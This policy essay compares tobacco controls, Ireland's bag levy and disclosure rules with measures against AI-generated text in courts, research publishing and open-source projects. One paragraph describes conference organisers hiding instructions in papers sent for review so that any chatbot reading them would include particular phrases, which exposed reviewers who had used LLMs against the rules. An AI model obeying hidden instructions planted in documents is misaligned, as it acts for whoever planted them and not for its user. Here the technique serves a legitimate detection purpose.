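Bans on tobacco advertising restrict sellers but not smokers. Chadwick (2025) reported for Euronews that Australian researchers pooled 16 studies with around half a million participants and linked the bans to 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. If a quarter of adults smoked without a ban, 20% lower odds would mean that about 21% smoked with one. The researchers expect comprehensive bans to achieve more, according to BMJ Group (2025), which published the analysis. But countries that ban tobacco advertising often take other measures against smoking too, which may account for part of the difference.

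Health warnings have a mixed record. A 1984 law put written warnings about cancer and heart disease on American cigarette packs, and Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, reports that many people consider them a failure because smokers ignore them. Canada added pictures of smoking's effects in 2000. Bubb cites an estimate that the pictures reduced the smoking rate by 12% to 20%, which would lower a rate of 25% to between 20% and 22%.

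When the US government tried to require similar pictures, a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2012 on free-speech grounds. The judges thought the pictures were meant to frighten people into quitting rather than just inform them. The full court overruled that decision two years later, in a case about meat labels.

Bubb shows that frightening people is a poor way to inform them. About 50 in every 100 smokers die of a smoking-related illness, and in one survey only 41.5% of smokers guessed a lower number. A warning picture that makes everyone more afraid moves those smokers closer to the truth and the other 58.5% further from it. The "AI-generated" label has a similar defect, since it lowered belief in both true and false headlines in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. This defect matters little for tobacco policy, which aims to reduce smoking, but a label that makes readers doubt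 an accurate article leaves them worse off.

Lawsuits against cigarette makers reduced smoking partly by raising prices and limiting advertising. In 1998 the largest American manufacturers settled claims by 46 states seeking to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up several kinds of advertising, and they raised their prices to cover the cost. The states could sue because they could add up their medical bills, but nobody keeps a similar record of the time readers lose to filler articles.

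### What smokers kept from their doctors

Disapproval of smoking also led some people to hide it when honesty would have helped them. In an American survey of 3,146 smokers and former smokers, 13% did not tell their health care provider that they smoked. Two-thirds of that group said they did not want a lecture, according to Live Science's *1 in 10 Smokers Keep the Habit Secret from Doctors*. *Nondisclosure of smoking status to health care providers* (Curry, Richardson and colleagues, 2013), which published the survey, calls this secrecy an unintended consequence of tobacco control's success.

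The figures do not prove that stigma was the reason, but other evidence suggests it was. Among 835 smokers in New York City in 2005, 8% had at some time kept their smoking secret from a doctor or other health worker. The odds of having done so were nearly three times as high among those who felt strongly that others looked down on smokers. Only 63 people had hidden their smoking, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just above one to seven. In interviews for *As for stigma?*, a study of lung cancer screening, one participant remembered not telling certain doctors things that could affect the participant's own health.

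Most smokers told their doctors the truth despite the stigma. They had a strong reason to, since a doctor who doesn't know may miss a disease or misjudge the risk of an anaesthetic. Writers who face the AI disclosure penalty gain much less from admitting they used AI, and their AI use is harder to notice than the smell of smoke on clothes, so a larger share of them probably stay silent.

### Ireland's 15-cent bag

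Irish shops used to give away about 1.2 billion plastic bags a year, according to a 2005 statement in the country's parliament, the Oireachtas (2005). In March 2002 the government introduced a levy of 15 cents on each bag, which customers paid at the till. Use fell by about 90%, as Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007) report in *The most popular tax in Europe?*

The money can hardly explain such a large fall. A household that took five bags a week would have paid 75 cents a week, or about €39 a year. But cashiers had previously handed out bags automatically, and the levy made shoppers decide each time whether to take one, often in front of other people. Refusing was easy because a reusable bag does the same job. Smokers are addicted and have no equally good substitute, which helps explain why they respond so much less to a higher price.

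The government also made the levy easy to accept. IEEP, a European environmental policy institute, notes that the revenue went to an environmental fund, so customers could not accuse shops of profiting from it. Shops reported and paid the levy with their value added tax, and their administrative costs were generally lower than their savings from buying and storing fewer bags. Certain food products were exempt for hygiene reasons. *Success of the Irish plastic bag tax* (Riley, 2008) cites a *New York Times* report that found strong public support and a change in attitudes to carrying plastic bags out of a shop.

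Some of the effect wore off. The trade press report *Plastic shopping bag tax will be increased* states that sales rose from a low of 85 million bags to 115 million in 2005 and were expected to reach 130 million the following year. That would still be 89% below the old total, but the minister responsible planned to raise the levy. The count also leaves out bags bought for other purposes. One Irish maker of bin liners said its sales had risen substantially, presumably because households no longer had free bags for their rubbish.

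Litter is a better test, because the levy's purpose was to reduce it. Plastic bags made up 5% of Ireland's litter before 2002 and less than 1% in 2007, according to MARLISCO's *The Plastic Bag Levy (Ireland)*.

A charge for posting could work in the same way on a person about to paste a chatbot's answer into a forum. It would have no such effect on a content farm, whose software posts thousands of articles without anyone pausing over each one. For the person, a warning without a charge might be enough, such as Wikipedia's warning about pasted chatbot text.

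### Labels that changed the product

A label can help people who never read it if it makes the producer change the product. Since 2006, American food labels have had to list the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Many manufacturers changed their recipes so they could list zero. Since 2016, Chile has required black warning signs on packaged foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, and some companies reformulated their products to fall below the limits. The Chilean law also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, so the warnings were not the only reason for the changes.

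Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) found the same pattern in other fields. Labels showing how much energy an appliance uses had a fairly weak effect on shoppers in most studies but a much stronger one on manufacturers. So many European appliances earned the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++. When some American cities and counties made restaurants post calorie counts, most studies found little change in what customers ordered. But fast-food chains there added more healthy main dishes than chains elsewhere did. The average calories in a main dish did not fall, because the highest-calorie dishes gained calories at the same time.

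Sellers respond to labels that their customers mostly ignore, and the reason is not obvious. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that sellers feel guilty or overestimate how closely people are watching them. If they are overestimating, they may respond less as they learn how few customers care.

The EU's rule for labelling generated text could affect publishers in a similar way. It exempts articles that an editor has properly reviewed, so a publisher who dislikes the label can avoid it by having the article reviewed, which also makes it more reliable. A Chilean biscuit maker can likewise avoid the warning by using less sugar. But nobody can tell from an article whether an editor checked it, whereas a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit.

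### A duty that most influencers neglected

EU consumer law requires people who advertise on social media to make this clear. In a check published in February 2024, the European Commission and authorities in 24 countries examined posts by 576 influencers. Of these, 97% published commercial content, but only 20% consistently disclosed it, according to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds that 38% did not use the disclosure labels that platforms provide. Many used vaguer words such as "collaboration" instead. Only 34% of the profiles showed the disclosure without the reader having to scroll or click.

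The authorities planned to investigate more than 300 of these influencers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024). Influencers want to be recognised, so the authorities could find them easily, and the platforms had already built the labels. Even so, most influencers did not comply consistently.

Outsiders can check food companies more easily than influencers. A follower cannot see whether a brand paid for a post, and the influencer fears that admitting it will put followers off. A small publisher of generated articles is in much the same position and may also be anonymous. The large companies that signed the EU's code on labelling are more like the food companies, because they have brands to protect and staff who deal with regulators.

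### Vermont's label for genetically engineered food

Opponents of a label often warn that it will frighten people away from something harmless. They commonly raised this objection to labelling genetically engineered food, which most scientists consider safe to eat. Vermont made such labels compulsory on 1 July 2016, with plain wording such as "produced with genetic engineering". A federal law overrode the rule within weeks, but the labels stayed on many products for months.

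*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) uses 7,871 survey responses to compare opinions in Vermont and the rest of the United States before and after mandatory labels appeared in Vermont. It reports that opposition to genetically engineered food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Earlier research had relied on hypothetical labels, while this study measured opinions after real labels appeared in shops.

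The size of the fall in opposition is much less certain than its direction. The 19% figure comes from a model that assumes opposition in Vermont would have kept rising without the labels. That model gives a fall of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while simpler models give 0.26 to 0.28 and the raw averages show even less of a fall.

| Survey | Average opposition in Vermont (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 |
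| March 2015 | 3.78 |
| March 2016, before the labels | 4.01 |
| November 2016, after the labels | 3.47 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 |

By March 2017, opposition had almost returned to its level of three years earlier. The two surveys also used different questions. Respondents in Vermont were asked whether they supported such food, and those elsewhere were asked how concerned they were about health hazards. The comparison may still be sound if both questions track the same feeling over time, but the difference is a reason for caution. The labels evidently did not cause the alarm that their opponents had predicted, though it is less clear that they calmed people for long.

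In Wallheimer's report for Purdue University, Lusk guesses that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and decided that the ingredients must be acceptable. Labels on generated text could reassure readers in the same way if respected publishers used them often. This is less likely in the EU, which exempts reviewed articles from labelling, because readers there will mostly see the label on text that nobody has checked.

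### The general case against compulsory disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider survey disclosure rules for loans, medical consent, online contracts and much else, and argue that such rules nearly always fail. For a disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right information, the company has to present it clearly, and the reader has to notice, understand and use it. If each stage went well 70% of the time, the disclosure would work only about a third of the time.

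Readers are the weakest part of this process because most people dislike making decisions and have too many to make. Ben-Shahar and Schneider later counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage signing, and each new one takes attention from the rest. They also argue that disclosure crowds out better rules, since legislators can agree on a notice more easily than on a ban or a tax. Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

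Disclosure can even make the discloser behave worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which advisers had a financial reason to mislead the people they advised. Those people ended up worse off when the advisers disclosed this, partly because disclosing it made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. People who run a website might likewise feel excused from checking an article once they have labelled it "AI-generated", though nobody appears to have tested this.

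Bubb replies that the argument fits only disclosures meant to help people reason carefully. A notice can also push people in one direction without teaching them anything. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average number of calories per purchase fell by 6%, even though customers became no better at knowing how many calories their food contained. Bubb concludes that regulators should test each disclosure and keep the ones that work. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts, a professor of law and business ethics, cites energy labels, fuel economy figures and company accounts, and argues that having to publish a figure can make a firm examine its own conduct.

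The replies convincingly defend some disclosures, particularly those that change how producers behave. But the label on generated text is already short and easy to understand, so simplifying it would achieve little. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone who saw the label took in its message and was persuaded by the text anyway. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning about crowding out may therefore be the most relevant part of their argument, because legislators who have passed a labelling law may feel less need to act directly against fake reviews or content farms.

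### Which conditions hold for generated text

Tobacco control and the Irish levy had several advantages that rules on generated text mostly lack.

| Condition | Cigarettes | Plastic bags in Ireland | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable sellers | Yes, apart from smugglers | Yes, registered shops | Partly: large model providers are easy to find, but many publishers are anonymous |
| Measurable product | Yes, in packs | Yes, in bags | Partly: providers can count tokens, but nobody can count harmful articles reliably |
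| Visible use | Yes, by sight and smell | Yes, at the till | Rarely |
| Available substitute | Partly, because nicotine is addictive | Yes, a reusable bag | For some: a journalist can write without a model, but a content farm has nothing as cheap |
| Agreed harm | Yes, after decades of dispute | Largely, because of litter | Only for some uses, such as fake reviews and invented citations |

The conditions hold best for a company that sells fake reviews under its own name or a lawyer who files an invented citation. They hold least well for an anonymous content farm that publishes accurate filler, because the publisher is hard to find and people may not agree that it has done anything wrong.

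Tobacco policy is also a misleading guide to what the goal should be. Every cigarette does some harm, so a government can count any fall in sales as progress. A fall in generated text might mean fewer fake reviews, or it might mean fewer translated menus and fewer letters from people who struggle to write. A higher price may also deter the wrong people most. Poor teenagers are healthier if they cannot afford cigarettes, but a price rise for generated text could take useful help away from a student writing in a second language, while a content farm could absorb the increase.

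Text is also speech. A government can openly try to make smoking unpopular, but trying to make a lawful kind of writing unpopular would interfere with how people express their opinions. The American judges who rejected the pictures on cigarette packs in 2012 objected to emotional pressure even when it was meant to save lives. A warning designed to put readers off AI-generated political essays would be harder to defend than one about lung cancer. Rules against fake reviews avoid this problem because they punish deception, whether a person or an AI wrote the review.

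## Courts, scholarly publishing and open-source software: the levers combined

Rules on generated text should work best where someone knows who the author is and can reject the text. Courts, scholarly publishers and open-source software projects (which publish their code and let outsiders propose changes) are in that position. All three have had trouble with text from LLMs and have responded with a mix of rules, bans, public embarrassment and changes to the rewards for submissions.

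### Invented citations in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked about the decisions, the lawyers handed over copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, the judge punished them for defending the citations as well as for filing them.

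A model can invent a citation in a second, but the other side may spend an hour searching for a source that doesn't exist. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) added that fake opinions can damage the reputation of the judges whose names appear on them.

Penalties have become more varied since *Mata*, and some are much heavier. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes several. In November 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer who had noticed the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. One Oregon case led to payments of $110,204, which may include the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning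 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another federal judge barred a lawyer from a case.

Other courts have been lenient. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The majority of a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care after the lawyer filed a brief with what a dissenting judge called an astonishing number of errors, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

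By Vaquill's count, the database held 587 American cases involving lawyers on 12 October 2026. Of these, 116 led to professional discipline and 158 to a payment, with a median of $3,000. Suppose a lawyer saves $600 worth of time by not checking a brief that contains a fake case, and has a 10% chance of being caught. If 27% of those caught pay $3,000, the expected payment is about $81. These payments alone therefore give lawyers little reason to check, though a suspension or a ruined reputation could do them far more harm.

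Professional discipline doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, and they made up 885 of the 1,492 American cases, or 59%. In Britain, they accounted for 64% of the first 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), although some of those entries are only suspected uses of AI. Courts can still dismiss these people's claims or order them to pay costs. But many of them use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not have a good legal database to check its answers against.

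Some courts now require people to certify that they have checked their citations. In 2026 one American state changed its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a certification rule on AI. Lawyers are already responsible for the contents of filings they sign, so for them a certificate is mainly a reminder to check before filing. People without a lawyer may learn from it that they are responsible for what they file.

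*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) describes a proposal to make everyone attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would add little work for honest filers, and careless ones would discover that a case didn't exist when they tried to find a copy. It would not stop someone who asks a chatbot for the copy, as the lawyers in *Mata* did.

### Why the number of cases rose and then fell

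American cases involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The increase could reflect a failure of deterrence, but also greater use of AI and better detection. For example, if the number of AI-assisted filings grew from 10,000 to 100,000 while the share caught with a fake citation fell from 1% to 0.5%, cases would rise from 100 to 500 even though lawyers had become more careful.

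Lawyers are using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That growth is too small to explain the rise in cases by itself, though the survey doesn't show how many documents each person wrote with AI.

Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and relies partly on referrals, so the database may have missed more early cases than recent ones. It also counts court decisions, not filings, and leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

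The number of new cases per quarter has recently fallen. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, including 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and does not consider invented citations a major problem, given how few cases there are.

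The decline may shrink as Charlotin adds older cases to the database. The database's total grew by 150 between 10 October and the November article, but only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. If Charlotin later found another 33 cases from the third quarter, that quarter's total would be 409, still lower than the first quarter's.

The evidence that better models caused the decline is also mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake, assuming the errors were independent. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin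 may still be right about 2026. More careful checking by lawyers would also reduce the count, and there is no way to tell from the database how much of the decline is due to checking and how much to better models.

A drop in fake citations may not reduce false statements about the law, because lawyers can also misstate real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed invented quotations to them. After someone pointed this out, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions, and the court imposed a $2,500 penalty. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Misstatements of real cases take longer to find than invented cases because someone has to read the case.

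### Papers, reviews and grant applications

Invented citations are far more common in research papers than in court decisions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist, and finds that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation, while a paper's two or three unpaid reviewers seldom check the reference list.

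Publishers and funders have mostly limited what people can submit. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. ArXiv can enforce the rule without detecting AI-generated text, because the rule applies to human work as well. It also delays honest authors, particularly those whose subject changes faster than papers can be reviewed.

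In May 2026 arXiv added a penalty for individual authors. If a paper contains clear proof that nobody checked a model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks, its authors face a one-year ban. After the ban, they must get each paper through peer review before posting it. Authors may still use LLMs.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025. Some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit resembles Amazon's cap on new books but is much harder to evade, because a scientist can't easily create a false identity with a university post and a publication record. The agency also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, a rule that is harder to enforce than the limit.

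Conferences can enforce limits on LLM use by rejecting the papers of people who break them. In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected 497 papers because each had an author who had agreed not to use an LLM when reviewing other people's work, then used one. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers sent out for review, telling chatbots to include particular phrases in their answers. This gave much better evidence than a detector's score, but it caught only reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file. The rejections also penalised co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

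Rules that rely on authors to disclose their AI use have achieved much less. By September 2023, surveys suggested that 25% to 30% of researchers had used LLM tools to help write manuscripts, according to Gray, but an earlier study found fewer than 500 papers from that year acknowledging such a tool. A study of journals' AI policies by He and Bu found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Many policies exempt copyediting, so some of these authors had nothing to declare, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between use and disclosure.

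There are no good figures yet on what the newer measures have achieved. The audit of references ends too early to test arXiv's ban, and the number of review articles on arXiv would fall simply because arXiv refuses them. A better test would be whether the share of invented references falls faster on arXiv than on similar sites without a ban.

### False alarms at curl

The best record of one gatekeeper trying several levers in turn comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In April 2019 the project started a "bug bounty", which paid people who reported security flaws. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026). The share of reports that were correct fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, partly because people asked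 chatbots to find flaws and submitted whatever the chatbots wrote.

Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. At 3.5 hours of work per report, finding one real vulnerability took about 23 hours when 15% of reports were valid, and 70 hours when 5% were. Some members of the security team had only three hours a week for curl.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, tried other measures before ending rewards. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that a form asking people to declare AI use worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because it would create work handling international payments and refunds and would put off some people who had found real flaws. Curl stopped paying rewards at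 the end of January 2026.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About six a month | 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | About two a week by July | Below 5% for the year | Yes |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% | No |

The quality of reports recovered within three months, but the end of the bounty probably wasn't the main reason. In early February, Stenberg thought ending it might not make much difference. He later wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that developers of many other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, had told him they had seen the same change. Almost every report to curl still involved AI, but the tools had become much better at finding real flaws, and the people using them may have become more skilled.

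The bounty also can't fully explain the bad reports. Comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, had no meaningful rise in reports over the same year, while a developer whose project had never paid rewards told Stenberg that its reports had increased by 600%. Ending the bounty may still have discouraged people from sending guesses in the hope of money, but curl changed its policy just as the tools improved, so nobody can measure the effect.

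By late spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg in *ignore the slop*. Bad reports had practically stopped, but good ones take longer to deal with because somebody has to fix the flaw. The team refused new reports for a month in the summer. When it reopened in August, it got seven in the first week, fewer than it had feared, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The relief didn't last, and since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can share the work.

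Much of this work has little practical benefit. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that a scanning service run by Anthropic sent to curl in November. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing worth fixing in the other four. Users had never run into many of the bugs. Accurate reports, like accurate filler articles, can take up more of other people's time than they are worth. But curl can't ignore them, because 81 of the vulnerabilities reported or found in 2026 had turned out to be real by late in the year.

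### Vouching for contributors

Most open-source projects that have a policy on AI allow its use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found policies in 118 of 1,000 popular projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a human to be involved. A later survey, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found that 83.3% of policies allowed AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbade it. Half of the dedicated policy files it tracked had already changed, often to tighten quality controls or make a person accountable.

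Some projects screen contributors instead of code. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which newcomers can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them. Projects can also block people by "denouncing" them. Projects can share their lists, so someone trusted by one may not need to be vouched for again at another (It's FOSS, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*).

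Vouching fixes the weakness that made curl's bans useless, because a new account starts with no trust. Sharing lists also gives people more reason to protect a good reputation. The burden falls on honest beginners who don't know anybody in the project, and a single unfair denouncement could follow a person between projects. The drawing project tldraw goes further and automatically closes code contributions from outsiders, according to Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution*. Nobody appears to have measured how many bad or good contributions either approach keeps out.

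### How one lever supplies what another lacks

A penalty works only if someone can identify the author and prove the offence. In the publishing condition, q therefore has two parts, and the expected penalty is

**i·e·L**

where i is the chance of identifying the author, e is the chance of proving the offence once the author is known, and L is the size of the penalty. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for one makes the others nearly useless. If a court always knows who signed a brief and proves one fake citation in ten, a $3,000 penalty has an expected cost of $300. If it could identify only one author in 100, the expected cost would be $3, and raising the penalty tenfold would bring it only to $30.

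| Field | Identity | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | The signature on the filing | A case that no legal database contains | Fines, costs, suspension |
| Scholarly publishing | Names and employers | A reference that does not exist, or a hidden phrase | Rejection or a ban |
| Open-source software | An account, which is easy to replace unless others vouch for it | A flaw that developers cannot reproduce | Closed reports, a ban, ridicule |

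Journals know who their authors are but rarely check for invented references, so they miss most of them. The curl team could usually prove that a report was wrong, but a ban meant little to someone with a new account. Free software that checks citations would help both courts and journals detect fake references. It would probably do more than larger fines, because most fake references now go unnoticed.

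Disapproval also depends on knowing who did something wrong and having reliable evidence of it. A court ruling that names a lawyer gives clients and colleagues both, unlike a rumour about someone's prose style. Being named also damages the lawyer's reputation, a penalty the judge doesn't have to calculate. It is heaviest for lawyers with good reputations, who can also best afford a fine.

### How the levers undermine one another

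Disclosure rules depend on people admitting that they used AI, but the disclosure penalty gives them a reason not to. At curl, reporters who admitted using AI on the form invited suspicion from a project that publicly ridiculed bad AI-written reports, and people stopped answering honestly after three or four reports. Researchers face a milder version of the same choice, which may be why so few acknowledge using an LLM.

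Several courts have addressed this by punishing lawyers more harshly for hiding an error than for admitting it. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In the suspension case, the judges likewise said that prompt disclosure and an apology might have reduced the penalty. Journals could similarly let authors correct errors they report themselves and ban authors who hide them. This approach works only if people who hide errors run a real risk of being caught.

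Publicising the signs of LLM use can also make them less reliable. In spring 2024, researchers reported that LLMs overuse certain words, and Gray describes how authors almost immediately stopped using the best-known ones. Less publicised words kept spreading, so authors were still using LLMs and only avoiding the words known to reveal it. Checking whether a reference exists doesn't have this problem, because authors can pass only by citing something real.

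Fines can weaken a norm when people treat them as prices. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

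A lawyer could similarly treat an occasional $1,000 fine as a cost of working faster. The growth in court cases doesn't prove that this has happened, since most of it may come from first offenders and wider use of AI. Courts also reduce the risk by combining fines with other penalties, such as a suspension or, in *Mata*, an order to write to the judges named on the fake opinions. People would be more likely to treat a $10 entry fee for security reports as a price, because those who pay it may feel entitled to an answer, however poor their report.

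Small charges do not always backfire. Ireland's levy on plastic bags succeeded, perhaps because taking a free bag had been normal and the charge displaced no sense of obligation. Lawyers, however, already accept a duty to check their citations, so courts should be careful not to suggest that paying a fine settles the matter.

### What carries over to the open web

Anyone can put up a website without a signature, an employer or another person's recommendation. For many content farms, i is therefore close to zero, and there is nobody to fine or discipline professionally. Accurate filler also provides little evidence, since it may cite nothing and make no false claims.

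The companies that pay a website are the closest equivalent to a court's register of lawyers. An advertising firm must know where to send its payments, so it could require publishers to prove their identity and share a list of banned publishers with its competitors, much as projects using Vouch share theirs. A banned content farm would then gain less from moving to a new web address, though it could still hire someone to act as its owner.

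Search engines could treat unknown sites as open-source projects treat newcomers, and show them to few people until established sites link to them. They already use links to judge quality, so this would mean giving links more weight. But an open-source project can lose some good contributors and still have enough. A search engine that ignored sites without such links would hide the Swedish rabbit breeder and most other small publishers, who have done nothing wrong and have nobody prominent to recommend them.

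Some of the improvement at curl may also occur where there is no gatekeeper. As models make fewer mistakes, careless people will publish fewer falsehoods, just as careless bug hunters now report fewer imaginary flaws. But content farms will also produce better prose at the same price, and they will have no more reason than before to publish less.
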